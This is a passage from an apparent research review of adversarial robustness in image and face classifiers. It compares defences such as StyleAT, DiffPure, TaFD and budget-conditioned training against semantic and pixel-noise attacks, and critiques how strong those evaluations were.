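| Training | LFW, budget 4 | LFW, 5 | LFW, 6 | VGG-Face, 4 | VGG-Face, 5 | VGG-Face, 6 |
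|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.8% | 41.7% | 33.8% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| DOA, adversarial patches | 85.6% | 54.6% | 42.6% | 38.1% | 27.1% | 16.1% |
| StyleAT without pixel noise | 79.6% | 46.3% | 38.0% | – | – | – |
| StyleAT | 86.6% | 54.2% | 47.2% | 41.9% | 27.7% | 18.1% |

StyleAT raised accuracy at every budget shown. The largest gain across both networks and datasets was for RepVGG on LFW at a budget of 5, where accuracy rose 20.9 points, from 43.5% to 64.4%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the defence generalises to unseen semantic attacks.

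The third row weakens that conclusion. StyleAT also trains on pixel noise, and DiffPrivate's edits seem to contain some. Without the noise, StyleAT's gain over the undefended network shrank to between 4 and 8 points, compared with 12 to 15 for the full method. At the largest budget, the smaller gain amounts to about nine of the 216 pairs. DOA trains on patches, not edited faces, yet it did better than the version without pixel noise at all three budgets. Most of StyleAT's protection against DiffPrivate therefore probably comes from its resistance to noise, and there is little evidence that training on StyleGAN's edits helps against a diffusion model's edits.

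Gains were much larger in the gray-box setting. For RepVGG on LFW at DiffPrivate's largest budget, StyleAT raised accuracy from 38.0% to 88.9%, while the best simple filter raised it to 69.9%. An attacker who knew about StyleAT reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, so roughly three quarters of the apparent gain depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points under DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points under BoundStyle. Shapira and colleagues suggest that purification works when the attack's changes match what a diffusion model can undo. A simpler explanation is that DiffPure removes faint adversarial noise, but a face that StyleGAN has made older already looks real. DiffPure may therefore leave the ageing in place and blur some of the remaining details that identify the person.

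Even DiffPure succeeded only against an attacker that did not know it was in use. A fair test of DiffPure against DiffPrivate would let the attacker search for changes that survive the cleaning, as Diff-PGD does.

### How strong were the tests?

An attack's success rate against a defended classifier is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, so the first thing to check is whether the attack was still improving when it stopped. Shapira and colleagues checked this on undefended networks and found that extending BoundStyle from 30 iterations to 50, or DiffPrivate from 70 to 250, lowered accuracy by less than a point. But an adversarially trained network can take longer to fool, as Baytaş and Deb's CIFAR-10 network did. The same check on the StyleAT-trained networks would show whether 30 iterations are enough for them.

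The second check is an adaptive attack, which means one designed for the particular defence. In TaFD, the method of Xie and colleagues, the choice of which part of the network processes a picture is a hard switch and has no useful gradient. To avoid gradient masking, they replaced the switch with a smooth approximation while computing the attack's gradient. They then let the attacker pursue two goals at once:

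$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{route}}$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, and the second pushes the picture into the wrong part of the network. As $\lambda$ grew, the router made more mistakes, and for pixel noise it was almost always wrong, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall for any of the seven attacks. Xie and colleagues explain that noise reshaped to resemble a colour change is less effective as noise, and that the two goals pull the search in different directions.

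This is more than most of the studies here attempted, but it rules out only one strategy. An attacker who does worse with the second goal will drop it. They could also attack each part of the network in turn and keep whichever picture works, or use a search without gradients, which would avoid the approximation.

AutoAttack provides a common test for pixel noise at the same budget, but these studies have no equivalent for style attacks. Each team chose its own generator, step size and limit, so 78.4% under GAT's attack and 73.3% success for the feature space attack can't be compared directly. A common test for style attacks would need a fixed generator or decoder, a budget that people have checked, and several different search methods.

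The closest thing to an independent test is Xie and colleagues' test of PUAT, which trains a classifier together with a generator of adversarial pictures. Trained on CIFAR-10 with the original procedure, the classifier was 79.3% accurate on clean pictures and 25.5% accurate under an improved PGD attack, but only 1.2% under the colour attack ACE and 3.6% under a spatial attack. It reached 31.5% under an attack that stays near the manifold of real pictures, where PUAT ought to do well. Training on generated pictures evidently doesn't guarantee protection against other natural-looking changes.

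Xie and colleagues were testing PUAT as a competitor, however, and may not have trained it well. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, their version classified only 2.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. Training failed in that case, which raises doubts about the CIFAR-10 network as well.

### Training on several attacks at once

If classifiers mainly resist attacks similar to the one they were trained on, an obvious response is to train them on every attack that seems likely. Xie and colleagues did this in 2026 with five attacks on CIFAR-10: improved PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget, improved PGD with an $L_2$ budget, ACE, the spatial attack and the on-manifold attack. Averaging the losses gave 47.9% accuracy on average and 92.1% on clean images, while TaFD reached 53.6% and 93.5%. MNG, an earlier method for combining attacks, was best against both PGD attacks, but its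 accuracy fell to 20.4% under the spatial attack.

These averages are well above those in the 2021 table, but the networks were trained on all the attacks. The study does not test TaFD on an attack left out of its training, whose pictures its router would have to send to a part of the network trained on something else. If an attacker can choose among the five attacks, TaFD's accuracy is at most 33.3%, its result under $L_\infty$ noise. The corresponding limit for simple averaging is 19.5%, so TaFD's advantage is larger in the worst case than on average.

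A trained classifier can lose accuracy even when only the attack's budget changes. Hou and Liu trained separate networks at budgets from 0 to 8/255 and tested each one at every budget. The most accurate network at a given budget was nearly always the one trained at that budget. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at 1/255 was 86.8% accurate at that budget but only 20.5% accurate at 8/255. A network trained at 8/255 was 43.1% accurate at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was nine points lower than that of the network trained at 1/255.

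Their remedy is a single network that takes the budget $\varepsilon$ as an extra input and uses it to adjust the features $F(x)$:

$$\big(1 + \Gamma(\varepsilon)\big) \odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

A small network computes a scale $\Gamma$ and a shift $B$ for every channel, the same kind of adjustment that style attacks use to fool a classifier. Training draws a different perturbation budget each time. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was 93.9% accurate on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255, roughly matching the network specialised for each case. The user still has to specify which budget to expect. Hou and Liu report that the network also copes when the actual budget differs from the specified one, but these results cover only pixel noise, and a budget of this kind cannot describe a change of lighting.

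Attackers can alter images in a growing number of ways. The 2026 attack of Song and colleagues edits a photograph's background, weather or surface material through written instructions, with at most 100 queries to the classifier. They tested it on eight ImageNet classifiers, including two with adversarial training, and report a higher success rate than four earlier query-based attacks on all eight. One of those earlier attacks fooled the adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 51.8% of images, so the edits must have fooled it on more than half. But that earlier attack used bounded pixel noise, which the network had trained on, so the network's defence was weak even against a familiar kind of attack. A test on a network with strong PGD training, or on one trained with a generator's images, would better show whether either kind of training helps against such edits.
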